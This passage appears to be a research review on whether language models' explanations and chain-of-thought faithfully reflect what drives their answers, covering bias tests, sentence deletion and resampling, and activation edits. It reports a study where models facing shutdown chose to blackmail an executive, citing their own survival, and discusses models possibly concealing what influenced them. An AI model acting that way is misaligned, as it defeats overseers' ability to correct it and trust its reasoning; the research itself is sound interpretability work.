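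The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and the individual cases are more informative. One medical question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. One of the bias questions asks whether a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, and its explanations never gave the people's identities as a reason. Removing the identities raised the rate at which it picked the person asking about prices from 8% to 95%. Matton and colleagues think the models' safety training causes refusals of this kind.

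The score can mislead when none of the features has much effect. When asked whether a wheelchair user or a jogger was productive, Claude always cited what the two were doing. Changing their activity had an effect of 0.03, and the effects of changing their location and their physical abilities were each 0.02. All three effects are negligible, but the explanation scored 0.82 because the method rescales effects within each question, which magnified the 0.01 difference. Scores are best read alongside the raw effects.

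GPT-4o also sometimes made mistakes in the rewriting. When it had to change the races in the drugs question, it changed the genders too. Its comments on coherence were so unreliable that Matton and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

### Searching for causes that explanations omit

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models screened job applicants, loan applications and university applications. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with more of a given concept and one with less. The method flags a concept if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

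The flagged concepts changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the flagged gender effects favoured women, and all the flagged race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found concepts that nobody had listed beforehand, such as formal tone in loan applications. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method detected 85% of these planted biases and correctly excluded every planted bias that the model stated openly.

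In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision flipped. That figure probably understates how often the model cited religion when it affected the decision. The reported significance level implies about 350 flips among 2,500 applications, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The model answered each version only once, so some flips may come from randomness in its output, a problem that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises for tests of self-explanations. If chance caused 130 flips in each direction, religion caused only about 90. The model cited religion in about 43 flips, so even if all of those were among the 90, it would have omitted religion in at least half of the cases where it mattered. Running each version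 several times would show how many flips were due to chance.

The method flagged few concepts for Grok 4.1 Fast because its output includes demographic details so often. But the method counts a dismissal such as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" as a citation. If the detail did change the decision, dismissing it is arguably worse than leaving it out.

A test that checks only for omissions also rewards a model for citing everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this by rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted detail if and only if the detail changed its decision.

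Other evidence shows that self-explanations carry real information about a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict what a model would do on altered inputs, with and without its explanation of the original decision. For the best models, seeing the explanation corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without it. Some explanations still misled badly. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to act against its stated reasons.

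### Cutting, corrupting and deleting reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an early test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues either cut this reasoning short or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between cutting the reasoning, which tests whether the model needs it, and inserting a mistake, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next.

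In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school maths problems, a deletion changed the answer 4.8% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. They call reasoning "decorative" when single sentences rarely matter and the reasoning as a whole doesn't improve accuracy much.

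Their result for Kimi-K2.5 shows that the deletion rate reveals little by itself. Kimi solved 96% of the maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. It depended heavily on the reasoning as a whole but hardly at all on any one sentence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing a single step rarely mattered, and attributed this to redundancy among the steps.

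### Resampling a sentence

Deletion also produces odd text. If the deleted sentence introduced a formula, later sentences still use the formula, and the model has to continue from a passage it would be unlikely to write. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write something else:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
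2. Cut it just after the sentence, and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, according to a numerical measure of similarity.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The importance of the sentence is again Σ q log(q/p), where p is an answer's probability with the original sentence and q is its probability with a different sentence in its place. For example, if a model gets a problem right 80% of the time with the original sentence and 30% of the time with a replacement, the importance is 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

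Each replacement is a sentence the model might have written at that point, and the model generates all the later text from it. Random sampling also serves the same purpose as randomisation in a trial, because with the preceding text fixed, only chance determines which sentence comes next.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its 13th sentence to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the chance of reaching the right answer, 19. The older approach of forcing an immediate answer didn't detect this effect, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across the problems, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that calculate. Many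 calculations follow from a plan the model has already made.

The method works poorly for sentences that the model almost always writes. If 95 of 100 replacements mean the same as the original, the estimate is based on only five unusual runs. The method also takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens (words or parts of words), so testing every sentence of one solution takes about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens.

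A model may also bring back the replaced idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system, facing shutdown, can blackmail an executive. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove by resampling, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail (0.001 to 0.003 on the same scale). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is good evidence that writing the motive down had little effect on the choice, but weaker evidence about the motive itself, since the prompt still described the shutdown.

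Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences urging doubt or caution barely changed the rate of blackmail, while resampled sentences with a similar meaning sometimes eliminated it. Part of the reason may be that some resampled sentences expressed not only doubt but also a decision to abandon the plan.

### Editing the text or the activations

A tester can also change a reasoning step by editing the network's activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. When they replaced the name in one step of its written reasoning, the model gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. When they instead copied in the new name's activations at one layer, it did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied those activations to a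 random position.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model uses its stated steps. It seems at least as likely that copying activations understates it, because the copied activations leave the old name in place in the layers below, while a text edit changes the step at every layer. Even copying activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

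Several 2026 studies looked for when a model's answer becomes fixed during its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. The probes often succeeded long before the text revealed the answer, especially on easy factual questions. The researchers then intervened by stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident, which cut token use by up to 80% on easy questions and 30% on hard science questions with similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in several families of models. The answer often becomes stable in a single step, and later steps leave its probability unchanged.

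Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on the newest commercial models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show only summaries of those models' reasoning, and editing a summary doesn't change the reasoning text that the model continued from.

### Omission, intent and description

When a concept changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is incomplete. The measurement doesn't show why the model left it out. The model may have no access to what influenced it, it may have learned from human writing that people rarely give such reasons, or it may be concealing the concept's influence. All three produce the same effects and citation rates, so a claim of concealment needs other evidence, for example that the model cites the concept when it has been led to believe nobody will read its reasoning.

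A sentence can also change the answer without describing how the model reached it. "Let me check that again" may lead to a correction, but it doesn't identify the error. In a more troubling example, Macar and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from portions of that reasoning of different lengths. The model gave the professor's answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. So the written steps did cause the answer, but they omitted why the model had written those steps rather than others. No single sentence revealed the hint, though the hinted reasoning contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.
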